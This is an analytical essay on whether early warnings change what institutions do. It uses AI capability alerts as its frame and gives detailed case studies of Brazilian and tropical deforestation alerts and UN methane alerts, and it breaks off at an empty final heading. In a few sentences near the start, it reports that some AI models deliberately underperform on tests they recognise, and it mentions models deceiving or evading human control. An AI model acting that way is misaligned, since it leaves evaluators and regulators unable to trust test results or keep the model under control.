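# Do Early Warnings About AI Capability Change What Regulators, Developers and Courts Do?

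## What counts as an alert, and how to tell whether it worked

An early warning about AI means telling someone with power that an AI system has a dangerous ability, or soon will, before anyone has used it to do harm. Most warnings concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at the time, and abilities such as breaking into computer systems, helping a novice make a biological weapon or evading human control. Independent testers, government institutes and the companies that build the models all issue warnings.

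It is hard to tell whether warnings change what their recipients do, because institutions act for many reasons at once and sometimes act out of public view. A regulator that issues a rule a month after a warning may have had it in draft for a year. A company that delays a model may have wanted time to fix something else. A ministry that shows no public response may have started preparing privately.

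In AI policy, the idea goes back at least to *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), by Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark. Whittlestone was then at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Clark was at the AI developer Anthropic. They argued that governments kept being caught off guard by technologies, such as facial recognition and deepfakes, that had been in research for more than a decade. They wanted governments to measure AI systems repeatedly so that changes would show. Early warning was one of six uses they listed. The computing power that goes into a language model tracks its potential impact, so a government that monitored where large amounts of computing power went would know who was about to build something powerful. They also warned that the scheme could fail if a government set up a measurement body that "doesn't quite connect to the right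 parts of government".

A good deal of the measuring is already being done, much of it outside government. Testers set a model tasks, such as exploiting a flaw in a practice network, and often compare its score with that of human experts. Developers run such tests before release and report the results in a system card, a document published with the model that describes its tests and safeguards. METR, a non-profit organisation in California, tests models from several developers and publishes results including the length of task each can complete. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs its own tests and publishes some of the findings. All these tests can miss a capability. Mehta (2026) notes in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* that some models can deliberately underperform on tests they recognise, and that outside evaluators often get less access to a model than the developer's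 own staff.

### From signal to action

An alert is a message sent to someone who could act on it, reporting that somebody has detected a specific change. A rising line on a public chart is not an alert by itself. *How to warn* (Meyer and Otto, 2016) makes much the same distinction between signs of trouble and actual warnings in the case of wars and massacres.

For an alert to lead to a timely response, four things have to happen. Someone detects the change. The message reaches a person or body with power to act. That recipient decides to act. The action comes in time to matter. The chance of the whole is the product of the four chances, each one conditional on the steps before it (the vertical bar reads "given"):

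P(timely response) = P(detected) × P(delivered | detected) × P(decided | delivered) × P(in time | decided)

In a hypothetical case, testers catch 90% of dangerous new abilities, 90% of those findings reach a regulator, the regulator decides to act on 30% of them, and half of its actions come in time. About 12% of dangerous abilities would then get a timely response (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.5). Improving the weakest step, the regulator's decision to act, would help more than improving the tests. Perfect detection would raise the share only to 13.5%, while doubling the rate at which the regulator decides to act, from 30% to 60%, would raise it to about 24%.

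The links also affect one another, which is easy to forget when multiplying them. Suppose the testers lower their threshold for raising an alert and now catch 99% of cases, but the regulator, with more alerts to review, acts on 25% of them instead of 30%. The product falls to 0.11, so the system as a whole performs worse even though the testers catch more cases.

Nobody has measured these probabilities for AI, but some writers argue that the middle links are weak. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a proposal for the United States, starts from the problem that nobody is clearly responsible for risks such as deception by a model. It proposes a government clearinghouse that would take reports from "finders" and pass them to "defenders", the agencies able to respond, ideally before the public learns of the capability. Two years later, Mehta was still describing the gap.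 He would put two US bodies in charge, the export-control bureau and the government's AI testing centre, but neither has a mandate to require AI incident reports or to enforce anything based on them.

Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that developers' own policies have a related weakness. The policies set clear internal triggers and name who decides, but they do not show outsiders the reasoning that would lead from a trigger to an action. In a crisis, each company and agency would therefore have to guess what the others meant to do.

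Timing, the last link, can fail even when the others hold. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025), a study of intelligence warnings, describes a critical point after which further warning helps less and less, because defences take time to mobilise. For example, the final messages about a Japanese attack reached Pearl Harbor on the morning of December 7, 1941. Ikani grades warnings by degree on analysis, communication and political receptivity, which match the first three links fairly well. But her standard for success is looser than the one above. She counts the American warnings of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine as a success because the Biden administration fully accepted them. Under the four-link test, acceptance is at most the third link, and one would still have to ask what the administration did with the time.

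### Capability alerts, incident reports and the scale of responses

A capability alert is a warning about what an AI system can do, given before any harm is known. An incident report is a notice that something has already gone wrong. The difference matters because an incident has a date, usually a victim and often an obvious culprit, whereas the recipient of a capability alert must decide whether to spend money or lose sales over something that may never happen. Some events are both an incident and a demonstration of capability, such as a model breaking into a real company's computers during a test of its hacking skill.

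*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Act has separate channels for serious-incident reports and "qualified alerts", which are formal warnings from a panel of scientists. The Act explicitly directs authorities to take measures, such as a market recall, only after serious incidents involving AI systems classed as high-risk. For the most powerful general-purpose models, the European Commission decides whether to intervene, even after an incident.

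Responses differ in force as well as speed. The scale below runs from weakest to strongest. The examples are invented, and all follow the same alert, that a new model can break into well-defended networks on its own.

| Response | Example |
|---|---|
| Statement | A minister tells parliament that the government takes the finding seriously |
| Request for information | A regulator asks the developer for its test results |
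| Voluntary commitment | The developer promises to limit access to the model |
| Binding rule | A new law requires outside testing before release |
| Sanction | A regulator fines a developer that skipped the tests |

A statement alone does not count as a response, but the scale includes it because recipients so often stop there. The scale ranks responses by legal force, so a higher rank does not always mean a greater effect. A weak law that nobody enforces can easily achieve less than a company's voluntary change. Whittlestone and Clark describe the 2018 Gender Shades audit, in which two researchers showed that commercial face-analysis systems performed unevenly across genders and skin types. IBM updated its systems in response, although no rule required it to.

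Regulators rarely see a capability directly. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market of AI developers, testers, customers and funders, with a regulator that escalates its interventions in steps and waits between them. The model makes the realistic assumption that nobody in the simulation can see the developers' true capabilities, so the regulator has to work from published scores, incidents and press coverage.

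### Why warnings fail to bring action

Two bodies of older research deal with this problem, and they disagree about whom to blame.

The first concerns wars and mass killings. In *Recasting the Warning-Response Problem* (2010), Christoph Meyer, a political scientist at King's College London, and three colleagues argued that researchers had concentrated on better prediction and neglected the conditions under which policymakers notice, accept, prioritise and respond to warnings. *Warning about war*, by Meyer, De Franco and Otto, tested the usual explanation for inaction, a lack of political will, on Rwanda in 1994, Darfur in 2003, Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014, and found it too simple. Whether a warning persuaded anyone also depended on the kind of conflict, the political context and the relationship between the source and the recipient.

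People remember warnings as better than they were. Meyer (2016) reports in *Over- and under-reaction to transboundary threats* that many of the supposedly plentiful early warnings of the Rwandan genocide lacked detail or credibility. Officials also hear warnings all the time, typically with a request for money attached, and they learn to look for the interest behind the claim. According to Meyer (2020), in *Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics*, the warners whom officials heed tend to have earned their trust beforehand, to share their broad outlook and to accept some professional risk. They also suggest what officials could do. Imperial College's pandemic model was influential in Britain in 2020 partly because it showed how deaths might develop under different policies.

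An AI developer that warns about its own product has the best evidence but also an obvious commercial interest, and an official with the habits Meyer describes will notice the interest first.

The second body of research comes from the EU's European Environment Agency, which published two volumes of case studies, in 2001 and 2013, on technologies and substances that turned out to be harmful, including lead in petrol, tobacco and DDT. According to Envirotech Online's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2013), the first volume dated the early warnings, traced how people used them, if at all, and set out the costs. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) treats the cases as evidence of how costly neglecting precaution can be. Poorly delivered warnings are less often the problem in these cases. A review on the website Irish Environment attributes the delays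 in the second volume largely to lobbying by vested interests.

The selection of cases explains some of this disagreement. The agency's collection covers hazards that proved real, so nearly every warning in it was right and nearly every response looks late. Meyer's group asked how the warnings would have looked to someone who did not yet know the outcome. Nobody yet knows the outcome of an AI alert that arrived last spring, so Meyer's standard is the more useful one, though it does not rule out lobbying.

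### The cost of false alarms

A system that never misses a danger will usually raise many false alarms, because dangerous cases are rare. In another invented example, 2 of 100 new models have a dangerous ability, and a test flags 90% of dangerous models but also 5% of harmless ones. On average it flags 1.8 dangerous models and 4.9 harmless ones, so only about a quarter of its alerts are right, even though the test sounds accurate.

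The European Environment Agency chapter *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013) concludes that people worry too much about false alarms, and that this fear should not hold back precaution where the evidence warrants it. The chapter examined 88 cases in which, according to The Nature Institute, someone had claimed that the feared risk was not real. Irish Environment reports that only 4 proved to be false alarms. The finding is a useful response to industry complaints, but it is not an error rate, because the 88 cases were disputed alarms about the environment and health rather than a sample of all alarms. Nothing comparable exists for AI.

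Meyer, by contrast, argues in a 2016 article that more warnings and quicker reactions could lead first to expensive mistakes and then to paralysis, as warnings exceed the capacity to respond. In the 2009 swine flu outbreak, the World Health Organization judged the spread of the virus correctly but was slow to recognise and communicate that it was no deadlier than ordinary flu, and many countries over-reacted. The damage can also last. Many people in Britain still remembered the accusations of over-reaction when the coronavirus arrived in 2020. Ikani gives a similar account of the French and German governments, which doubted the American warnings of early 2022 in good part because of the intelligence failure over Iraq two decades before.

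A few false alarms about AI could discredit the next warning. Mengesha expects false positives to create pressure to relax safety standards. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* warns that companies afraid of liability may report everything and overwhelm the people who have to read the reports.

Ikani draws on earlier intelligence research to point out that successful warnings often look like false alarms, because someone acted and the harm never came. If a developer restricts a model after an alert and no attack follows, the restriction may have worked or there may never have been much to fear, and the lack of an attack fits both explanations equally well.

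### What would have happened anyway

Choosing between such explanations requires the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the alert. The invented regulator described earlier acts in time in 12 cases out of 100. If newspaper stories or a pending election would have led it to act in time in 10 of those 12 anyway, the alerts account for only 2. The record of dates would be the same if the alerts accounted for all 12.

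Dates are the easiest evidence to get. A before-and-after comparison shows whether behaviour changed after the alert, and a short response lag, the time from the event or its detection to the first action, makes a connection more plausible. But these comparisons can mislead. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) compares a standardised measure of risk from self-driving cars in the six months before and after each of 17 events. The measure fell by 1.17 standard deviations after one federal policy in 2016 and rose by 1.97 after another in 2017, and neither change was statistically distinguishable from chance. Uber suspended its tests within nine days of a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, so a six-month window mixes the shock with the reaction to it.

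Documents can help when dates cannot show whether an alert worked. Ikani used 23 public records on three crises to establish which warnings were sent, when and to whom. Minutes or a legal order may also give a reason for a decision. If the reason cites the alert, that is good evidence that the alert reached the decision-maker, but weaker evidence that it was decisive, because officials write their reasons for an audience and a scientific warning is a respectable reason to give.

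The evidence on AI capability alerts consists almost entirely of dates and documents. No published study appears to have isolated the effect of an alert on what an institution did next. Dave and colleagues used simulation partly because questions about how testing changes the behaviour of developers and regulators are counterfactual, and experimental data are often missing. So we can usually show that an action followed a warning in the AI cases, but only sometimes that the warning probably caused it.

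The strongest usable evidence comes from natural experiments, in which chance, or something close to it, decides who gets an alert. The behavior of people who don't get one indicates what the others would have done without it. Satellite monitoring of Brazil's forests is an example, because clouds hide some of the land and prevent alerts there.

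## Satellite deforestation alerts in Brazil and the tropics

In the early 2000s Brazil cleared more tropical forest than any other country. By 2004 it had lost over 600,000 square kilometres, nearly 15% of its original Amazon forest, and most of the clearing was illegal. *DETER-ing Deforestation in the Amazon* (Assunção, Gandour and Rocha, 2023) reports that officials, in informal conversations, put the illegal share above 90%. Those who cleared the forest mostly wanted the land rather than the timber, either for cattle or to lay claim to public forest. They tended to stay afterwards, so the authorities had a fair chance of identifying them.

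That job belonged to Ibama, the federal agency that enforces environmental law. In the early 2000s it relied on its own intelligence and on anonymous calls to a hotline. Helicopters covered little ground and put officers in danger. Officers often arrived after the clearing was finished.

In 2004 Brazil's government launched an action plan against deforestation, centred on DETER, a system of satellite alerts. In less than a decade the rate of clearing fell by nearly 85%. That fall alone doesn't show that the alerts worked, because the plan also created protected areas where forest was under pressure, and from 2008 the government published a list of the municipalities with the most intense recent clearing. Farm prices also affect how much forest people clear.

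### How DETER works

INPE, Brazil's space research institute, developed DETER for Ibama's use. In the years economists have studied, a sensor on the Terra satellite photographed the whole Brazilian Amazon every day at a resolution of 250 metres. The system identified which land in each image had vegetation, then compared images of the same place from two dates. Wherever vegetation had disappeared, INPE issued an alert with the location. Ibama received maps of these alerts every two weeks at first, and every weekday from 2011.

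Ibama's officers then travelled to the site. If they found evidence of illegal clearing, they almost always issued a fine. They could add heavier penalties, such as placing the land under an embargo, which blocks access to rural credit, and seizing or destroying equipment and products. Offenders also risked civil and criminal charges. A fine alone was a fairly weak punishment because the government collects few of the fines that Ibama issues in the Amazon.

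The heaviest penalties depended on officers arriving quickly. An officer who finds a tractor at work in an illegal clearing can destroy it on the spot, which costs the owner a lot of money. But owners rarely leave expensive machines in a finished clearing, so an officer who arrives a few weeks late usually finds nothing to destroy. Before DETER, officers usually arrived late. DETER's alerts raised the chance of catching people in the act.

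DETER improved three of the four links in the chain together: detection, delivery and timing. The fourth, deciding to act, was already part of Ibama's ordinary work. Its officers received a location, an apparent offence and a list of penalties they could impose themselves. Few recipients of an AI capability alert get such specific information or have such powers.

### What clouds reveal about enforcement

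Comparing places with many fines to places with few is a misleading way to measure the effect of enforcement, because enforcement and deforestation affect each other. Officers discourage clearing, but a municipality may also have many fines because Ibama sent officers there in response to heavy deforestation. When Assunção and colleagues ran the simple regression, these two effects roughly cancelled out and the coefficient was almost exactly zero (0.0002), which could be misread as evidence that enforcement does nothing.

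To separate the two directions of causation, the researchers needed something that changed where officers went but had no other connection to clearing. They used cloud cover as what economists call an instrument. When clouds blocked alerts for an area, Ibama was less likely to send officers there, even if people were cutting trees. Cloud cover works a little like a lottery that denies some municipalities their alerts in some years.

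The data cover 521 Amazon municipalities from 2006 to 2016. The researchers measured deforestation with PRODES, a separate INPE system that maps clearings once a year from sharper satellite images. They had no records of where Ibama deployed its officers, so they used the number of deforestation fines in each municipality as a substitute. This is reasonable because officers who found illegal clearing nearly always issued a fine, whether or not anyone paid it.

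The analysis has two steps. The first relates fines to clouds:

Fines(i,t) = β·Clouds(i,t) + γ·X(i,t) + α(i) + φ(t) + ε(i,t)

Here i is a municipality and t is a year. Clouds(i,t) is the average share of the municipality that was hidden from DETER that year, and β is the change in fines associated with it. X is a set of other measurements, including rainfall and temperature. α(i) accounts for permanent differences between municipalities, such as soil, and φ(t) accounts for anything that affects the whole Amazon in a given year. ε(i,t) is the unexplained remainder.

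The second step relates deforestation to the previous year's fines:

Deforestation(i,t) = δ·Fines(i,t−1) + θ·X(i,t) + ψ(i) + λ(t) + ξ(i,t)

The last three terms play the same roles as before, but the researchers replaced the actual number of fines with the number predicted from cloud cover. The coefficient δ therefore reflects only the variation in enforcement that clouds caused. They used a one-year lag because they expected people who saw officers in one year to revise their plans for the next.

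This method assumes that clouds affect deforestation only through enforcement. Clouds come with rain, which may affect clearing directly, so the regressions control for weather. Clouds could also hide clearings from PRODES, which would make cloudy places look better preserved than they are. PRODES uses dry-season images to limit this, and the researchers controlled for areas not visible in the images. No statistical test can fully prove the assumption, but one check supports it. If clouds reduce fines by blocking alerts, next year's clouds should be unrelated to this year's fines, and Assunção and colleagues found no significant relationship.

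Cloud cover reduced enforcement. In the simplest yearly regression, the average number of fines fell by 5.6% when cloud cover rose by 10 percentage points. In the monthly data, fines fell significantly about two months after cloud cover rose, which gives a rough idea of Ibama's response lag. That lag fits a process in which a visit and its paperwork take some weeks.

Enforcement, in turn, reduced deforestation. Each additional fine in a municipality was associated with roughly 5% less clearing there the following year (estimated coefficient −0.0503). Assunção and colleagues calculate that raising monitoring and enforcement by half in the average municipality, which had 10.5 fines, would cut deforestation there by about 25%.

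The 25% figure is better to quote than the larger one from an earlier working paper. *DETERring Deforestation in the Amazon* (Assunção, Gandour and Rocha, 2019) estimated that halving enforcement would raise deforestation by 44%. The 25% figure describes the opposite change, so the two aren't directly comparable. They also rely on different scalings of the deforestation data. With the published coefficient, halving enforcement would raise deforestation by about 30% (e^(0.0503 × 10.5/2) ≈ 1.30). The published article also reports an estimate using the scaling behind the 44% figure, but its standard error is large enough that the usual 95% interval includes zero.

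That figure is imprecise. The standard error on δ is 0.0235, so the 95% interval runs from about −0.096 to −0.004, which means that raising enforcement by half might cut clearing by anywhere from 2% to 50%. The link between clouds and fines is also only just strong enough for the method. Its first-stage F-statistic, which measures that strength, is 10.11, and economists often want at least 10.

The 2019 version of the study tested whether local enforcement pushed clearing into neighboring municipalities. It found that clearing also fell in municipalities near those where Ibama had been active. People in the whole area may have concluded that they were more likely to get caught. They also could not easily hide clearing under cloud cover, because the clouds moved within the year and left the cleared land visible to satellites.

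To simulate a history without DETER, the researchers set fines back to their average level from 2002 to 2004. They estimated that Brazil would have lost 279,000 square kilometres of forest from 2007 to 2016, compared with the 69,500 it actually lost. With no enforcement at all, they estimated a loss of 338,000. These totals are less reliable than the 25% estimate because they apply a relationship measured from moderate changes in cloud cover to a very large change in enforcement. In the first simulation, the researchers also attributed the whole rise in fines after 2004 to DETER, although the action plan changed other parts of Ibama's work too.

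### Enforcement steered by alerts

The study measures the effect of enforcement guided by alerts, not of alerts alone. But combining the two steps gives an estimate closer to the effect of the alerts themselves. In the sample for the main result, a municipality received about one fewer fine (0.97) when cloud hid another 10 percentage points of its area from the police. Multiplying that by δ gives about 5% more deforestation the next year.

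This is probably the closest anyone has come to measuring what happens when an alert fails to arrive. But the figure applies to alerts backed by a working enforcement agency, Ibama. If its officers had ignored the alerts, clouds would not have affected fines, and none of the later effects would have followed.

The study also can't show why enforcement worked. People may have cleared less because they feared getting caught or because Ibama had destroyed their machinery. Assunção and colleagues think both contributed. The difference matters for other kinds of alert because deterrence needs only a credible threat, while destroying machinery requires officers on the ground every time.

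### The 2026 reanalysis

*Randomization Inference for Dynamic Causal Effects in Short Panels with Autoregressive Instruments* (Picchetti, 2026) reanalyses the cloud data with a new statistical method. It starts from the fact that a municipality that is unusually cloudy one year tends to be somewhat cloudier than usual the next, with about a third of the deviation carrying over. This makes cloud cover less like a lottery, and the original estimate may mix the effect of one year's enforcement with the effects of enforcement in neighbouring years.

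Picchetti's remedy is to keep only the surprise in each year's clouds, by subtracting the part that the previous year predicts:

Surprise(i,t) = Clouds(i,t) − ρ·Clouds(i,t−1)

ρ is the share that carries over. Picchetti then repeatedly shuffles the surprises at random among municipalities within each year and counts how often the shuffled data produce a link with deforestation as strong as the real one. If that almost never happens, chance is a poor explanation for the real link. Because ρ is not known exactly, Picchetti repeats the test for many possible values and reports the least favourable result.

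With this method, the coefficient shrinks from −0.050 to −0.036, which implies that raising enforcement by half cuts clearing by about 19% in the average municipality. When Picchetti considers only the values of ρ that fit the data, the test rejects the hypothesis that enforcement had no effect (p = 0.014). Fines also appear to reduce clearing for up to two years, after which the effect fades.

Other results give less support to the original study. If the test allows for every conceivable value of ρ, it no longer rejects zero effect (p = 0.35). That alone means little, because in Picchetti's simulations of moderately persistent clouds this version of the test missed a real effect every time. A variant that uses state averages is a more serious challenge, because even the more sensitive version of the test then finds no evidence of an effect (p = 0.69). When Picchetti repeated the original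 analysis, the coefficient was the same, but the F-statistic was 8.1, below the conventional minimum.

Together, the two studies make it likely that alert-led enforcement reduced deforestation in the Amazon, but the size of the reduction is much less certain than a single figure of 25% suggests.

### Free alerts in 22 countries

Ibama was an unusual recipient because DETER existed to serve it, whereas most alerts are available to anyone who wants them. GLAD, a system from the University of Maryland, has used images from the Landsat satellites to publish free deforestation alerts for tropical countries since 2016. Anyone can read them on the website Global Forest Watch or subscribe to emails about a particular area.

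Moffette, Alix-Garcia and colleagues, in *Near Real-Time Forest Monitoring Can Decrease Deforestation*, studied the alert system in 22 countries. They drew a random sample of forested squares, each one kilometre across, and tested whether deforestation falls when alerts are merely available and whether it falls where somebody has subscribed to alerts for that area.

Countries that had early access to the alerts did not do significantly better than countries that got access later. Subscribing to the alerts lowered the probability of deforestation only in Africa, by 18% relative to the years before 2016. The drop was largest in protected areas and in concessions, which are tracts that a government has licensed to a company, where somebody already has a rule to enforce and a reason to enforce it.

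The 18% is a reduction in the probability that a square lost forest. Lundeberg's *Alert System Shows Potential for Reducing Deforestation, Mitigating Climate Change* describes it as 18% less forest loss, which isn't quite the same because clearings vary in size. According to Global Forest Watch's *Use of GLAD Alerts Led to 18% Reduction in Deforestation* (2021), the effect came to about 50,000 hectares of forest a year.

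Fanny Moffette, who led the study, suggested to Lundeberg that the effect appeared only in Africa because GLAD added more there, while countries such as Indonesia and Peru already had monitoring systems. Colombia and Venezuela, a large part of the sample, also went through serious political unrest in those years. Global Forest Watch adds that too few people in Asia may have been using its alerts for an effect to show. These are sensible guesses, but there may also have been an effect outside Africa that the study could not detect. Global Forest Watch reports that monitoring was associated with less deforestation on average across the tropics, though only the African result was statistically significant.

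The larger problem is that people choose whether to subscribe, and they tend to watch forests that are already in danger, which would make subscriptions look useless or even harmful. To limit this problem, the researchers used the roles that subscribers gave when they signed up, such as researcher or park ranger, to count only those likely to act on an alert. They also controlled for factors such as altitude, soil type and distance to roads.

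Global Forest Watch, which provides the alerts and benefits from favorable findings about them, says the researchers designed the study to find the smallest possible effect, so the true effect is probably larger. That may be right for subscribers who monitor places at high risk of deforestation. But selection can also make the estimate too large. For example, a national park might win a grant, hire twenty rangers and sign up for alerts in the same month. If the rangers then reduced deforestation, the study would attribute the reduction to the subscription. Controlling for soil and roads wouldn't correct this error, and neither would a list of job titles.

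### A randomised trial in Peru

The most reliable way to avoid self-selection is to choose at random who gets the alerts. Slough, Kopas and Urpelainen (2021), in *Satellite-based deforestation alerts with training and incentives for patrolling facilitate community monitoring*, did this with indigenous communities in the Peruvian Amazon. They started from the observation that alerts rarely reach the people whom deforestation affects most directly, even though governments had paid for detection.

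Global Forest Watch ran the trial in Loreto, in north-eastern Peru, with the Rainforest Foundation US, the indigenous organisation ORPIO and the researchers. Of 76 communities, 39 were chosen at random for the programme, although the World Resources Institute's *Global Forest Watch Helps Indigenous Peoples Reduce Deforestation* gives the number of participants as 36. The chosen communities elected forest monitors, who received training and incentives to patrol. Raven's *Partnership Lessons 8* adds that the programme supplied satellite data, updated monthly, and smartphones with a monitoring app.

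Global Forest Watch's *Supplied with Tech, Indigenous Forest Monitors Curb Deforestation* (2021) describes how monitors used deforestation alerts in the community of Vista Hermosa. One monitor saw pink squares on her phone, each marking an alert inside the community's boundary. She and her colleagues walked to the place, found stumps and cleared land, took photographs and reported back to the community.

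The programme reduced deforestation. The Thomson Reuters Foundation (2021) reports that participating communities lost an average of 8.4 fewer hectares of tree cover than communities outside the programme in the first year, and 3.3 fewer in the second. Over two years, that is 11.7 hectares per community, or roughly 450 hectares across all 39. These amounts are small compared with the Amazon as a whole, but because communities were randomly assigned, there is much stronger evidence that the programme caused the reduction than that subscriptions caused the African result.

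The trial can't separate the effects of the programme's parts. The same communities got the alerts, phones, training and incentives, so the alerts might have contributed most of the effect or very little of it. Adding a group that received only the alerts would have helped. Still, GLAD alerts were already free to anyone with an internet connection, including people in communities outside the programme. The trial is therefore better evidence about getting alerts to people and equipping them to respond than about whether it matters that alerts exist. The smaller effect in the second year is also a concern, because the programme depends on people continuing to walk through the forest every month.

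### When enforcement weakened

If alerts work mainly through the people who respond to them, deforestation should rise when those people lose money or political support, even if the satellites keep running. Brazil came close to these conditions under President Jair Bolsonaro, who took office in 2019. Kuschnig (2023) describes how environmental law was gradually dismantled, the bodies responsible for monitoring and enforcement were weakened, and political speech became more hostile to environmental protection. The government's original 2020 budget proposed cutting funds for environmental monitoring and enforcement by up to half, as Assunção and colleagues noted in 2019 when they gave their 44% estimate.

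Deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon reached a twelve-year high in 2020. This is consistent with the cloud-cover study, but it is not a second measurement of the same effect, because several things changed at once and there was no unaffected group of municipalities for comparison. A president who attacks environmental rules may also encourage clearing directly, by convincing people that nobody will punish them, even before the agency loses any officers.

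The episode doesn't cleanly separate the alerts from the response either. Kuschnig counts monitoring bodies among the institutions that eroded, so the warnings themselves may have weakened too. But INPE's satellite system had been in place for about fifteen years by then, and deforestation still rose.

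## Methane and air-pollution alerts

Methane has about 80 times the warming effect of carbon dioxide over twenty years, but it stays in the atmosphere for only about a decade, so stopping a large leak helps quickly. Oil and gas sites release it through corroded pipes, faulty valves and flares that have gone out. Repairs are often cheap, and the operator can sell the gas it saves. An alert can give a leak's exact location. If warnings can work without legal force, methane should be one of the easier cases.

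The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) has been sending methane alerts since 2023. Recipients are free to ignore them, and most do, whereas Brazil's Ibama received satellite alerts because enforcement was its job.

### Alerts that recipients may ignore

According to UNEP's *MARS frequently asked questions*, the Methane Alert and Response System (MARS) starts with satellites that cover large areas and detect regions with unusually high methane. Higher-resolution satellites then search those regions until UNEP's analysts can match a plume to one facility. AI models do much of the sorting, but an analyst checks every detection before UNEP sends a notice, according to the UN press release *AI helping UN detect methane emissions* (UNRIC, 2026). The notice goes to a government contact, and also to the operator if it belongs to UNEP's voluntary reporting partnership for oil and gas companies. UNEP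 asks what caused the plume and what anyone did about it, and continues to monitor the site.

UNEP counts a "response" when the recipient sends back detailed information about the event, which may describe a repair or explain why there was none. The cumulative totals below come from UNEP's 2023 report, *An Eye on Methane 2024* (2024), *An Eye on Methane 2025* (2025) and 2026 announcement.

| Date | Alerts since launch | Share with a reply | Documented fixes |
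|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot phase, 2023 | 127 | – | 1 |
| Autumn 2024 | 1,225 | 1% | 6 |
| October 2025 | over 3,500 | 12% | 25 |
| June 2026 | over 5,000 | 13% | over 40 |

Recipients acknowledged 523 of the 1,225 plumes they were alerted to in 2024 but sent useful information about only 15. Companies explained a larger share than governments did, 8 of the 141 plumes UNEP had told them about compared with 7 of 1,225. The companies own the equipment and had already volunteered to measure their emissions, so they were probably more willing than most to respond.

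The rise in the reply rate from 1% to 12% overstates the improvement. UNEP credits the rise partly to closer contact with recipients, but in 2025 it also changed what it counted. Each notice used to cover a single plume, but notices now group plumes by source, so one reply about a leaking well can cover every plume from that well. The 2025 figures imply about four plumes per source. If the same was true in 2024, the 1,225 plumes came from roughly 300 sources. If each of the 15 replies concerned a different source, the reply rate would have been 5%. On that rough estimate, the rate more than doubled rather than rising twelvefold.

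At about the same time, in December 2024, UNEP also began publishing whether anyone had replied about each plume. Personal contact, a new way of counting and public exposure all started together, so we can't tell from the reply rate which of them mattered.

Response rates also vary widely between countries. By June 2026, ten countries answered at least 80% of their alerts, yet the global rate was 13%, so countries that seldom answer must receive most of the alerts. Argentina, Yemen and Oman, which had near-complete reply rates in 2025, had together received 27 of the first 1,225 alerts, while Turkmenistan had received 388. Satellites detect methane best over dry, flat land, so these counts don't rank countries by how much they leak. In 2026 Turkmenistan was answering about 20% of its alerts and had stopped eight large leaks, according to National Herald's *Turkmenistan begins fixing methane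 mega-leaks after years of scrutiny & criticism*.

Progress on the 80% target continued after June. Business News This Week's *UNEP, nations show real progress on reducing methane emissions* (2026), which carries a UNEP statement from November, lists Azerbaijan, Canada, Iraq and Libya as new members of the group and gives a total of 13 countries. Adding four to the earlier ten would give 14, so one country has apparently left the group, unless UNEP changed its method again.

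A lack of equipment only partly explains why alerts go unanswered. Yemen's national oil company has almost no methane detectors but still investigates every alert. In Kazakhstan, a company's staff used soap foam to find a leaking valve. Legal authority seems to matter more. Argentina's provinces own their natural resources, and provincial officials answer every alert. After an alert in Neuquén province, inspectors visited the site and found that the operator had released gas without burning it, contrary to what it had first told them.

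The International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy policy, prepared a guide with the UN Environment Programme called *Responding to Satellite Notifications from the Methane Alert and Response System*. It proposes five steps, from receiving an alert to reporting back, with a deadline of 30, 60 or 90 days depending on the size of the leak and whether it recurs. The guide is not binding, but it advises governments to give their officials clear legal power to make operators reply, hand over information and act.

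### Which repairs the alerts caused

The best-known repair took place at Hassi Messaoud, an Algerian oilfield. A gas disposal facility there had been leaking since at least 1999, the date of a Landsat image that shows a plume. UNEP estimates that it released about 27,500 tonnes of methane a year, with a near-term climate effect similar to that of almost 500,000 cars. UNEP sent several alerts during 2024, and in September it raised the leak in person with officials and company staff at a training session in Algeria. Satellite data still showed the plume on October 7, but it was gone on October 14.

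There was no comparison group, but a leak that had lasted 25 years was unlikely to stop in those few weeks by coincidence, so the alerts probably caused the repair. However, written notices had been arriving for months before the meeting, so the meeting may have contributed more than another satellite image would have.

A leak in Nigeria is better documented. UNEP detected it on June 22, 2024, and notified the government and the operator, Eni, on June 26 and 27. Within a few weeks Eni traced the gas to a compressor unit, shut the station down and replaced a faulty joint. An August image showed no plume, but older images showed that the plant had been leaking since at least the previous December.

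Other cases on UNEP's list are much weaker evidence that alerts lead to repairs. UNEP describes its 25 cases in 2025 as reductions that MARS "facilitated or verified", and verifying a repair does not mean causing it. At Zaggut in Libya, strong wind blew out a flare on June 6, 2025, and the operator relit it once it had safety clearance. The event lasted about four hours, so a satellite notice could hardly have arrived in time to affect it. UNEP still lists it among actions taken in response to its notifications.

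MARS staff reported in 2026 that they had told operators and governments about more than 1,500 sources, received explanations for more than 170 and confirmed lasting fixes at nearly 25. Irakulis-Loitxate, Demeter and colleagues (2026) explain in *Three years of UNEP's Methane Alert and Response System* that most of the plumes in these replies came from short, permitted events such as planned work and emergency releases. Some other leaks will take years to repair. The low repair rate therefore doesn't mean that recipients left every other leak running. But the explanations come from the minority who replied, and operators with an innocent explanation have more reason to reply.

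### A duty to investigate

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) designed a system that does not allow operators to ignore alerts. Its Super Emitter Program, part of a 2024 rule on oil and gas sites, lets outside groups report leaks once the EPA has certified the groups and approved their detection technology. A group can report any release of at least 100 kilograms of methane an hour, roughly the smallest leak that MARS can detect. It must submit the report within 15 days of detecting the release.

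The EPA reviews the report and passes it to the operator, who then has five days to begin an investigation and 15 days to report the result. If the leak is continuing, the operator's report must include a plan and a target date for ending it. Not counting the EPA's review, at most 30 days should pass between the detection and the operator's report.

This design changes the step at which most MARS alerts fail. An operator can still decide that it has nothing to repair, but it must first investigate and then report its answer to a regulator. Certification gives some protection against false alarms, because a group that wants to keep sending alerts has a reason to make them accurate.

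The duty has not been properly tested. The EPA began reconsidering the wider rule in 2025. That July it postponed the Super Emitter Program until January 22, 2027, and in December it confirmed the delay. So there is no American reply rate to compare with UNEP's 13%.

### Predictable tests, altered readings and public complaints

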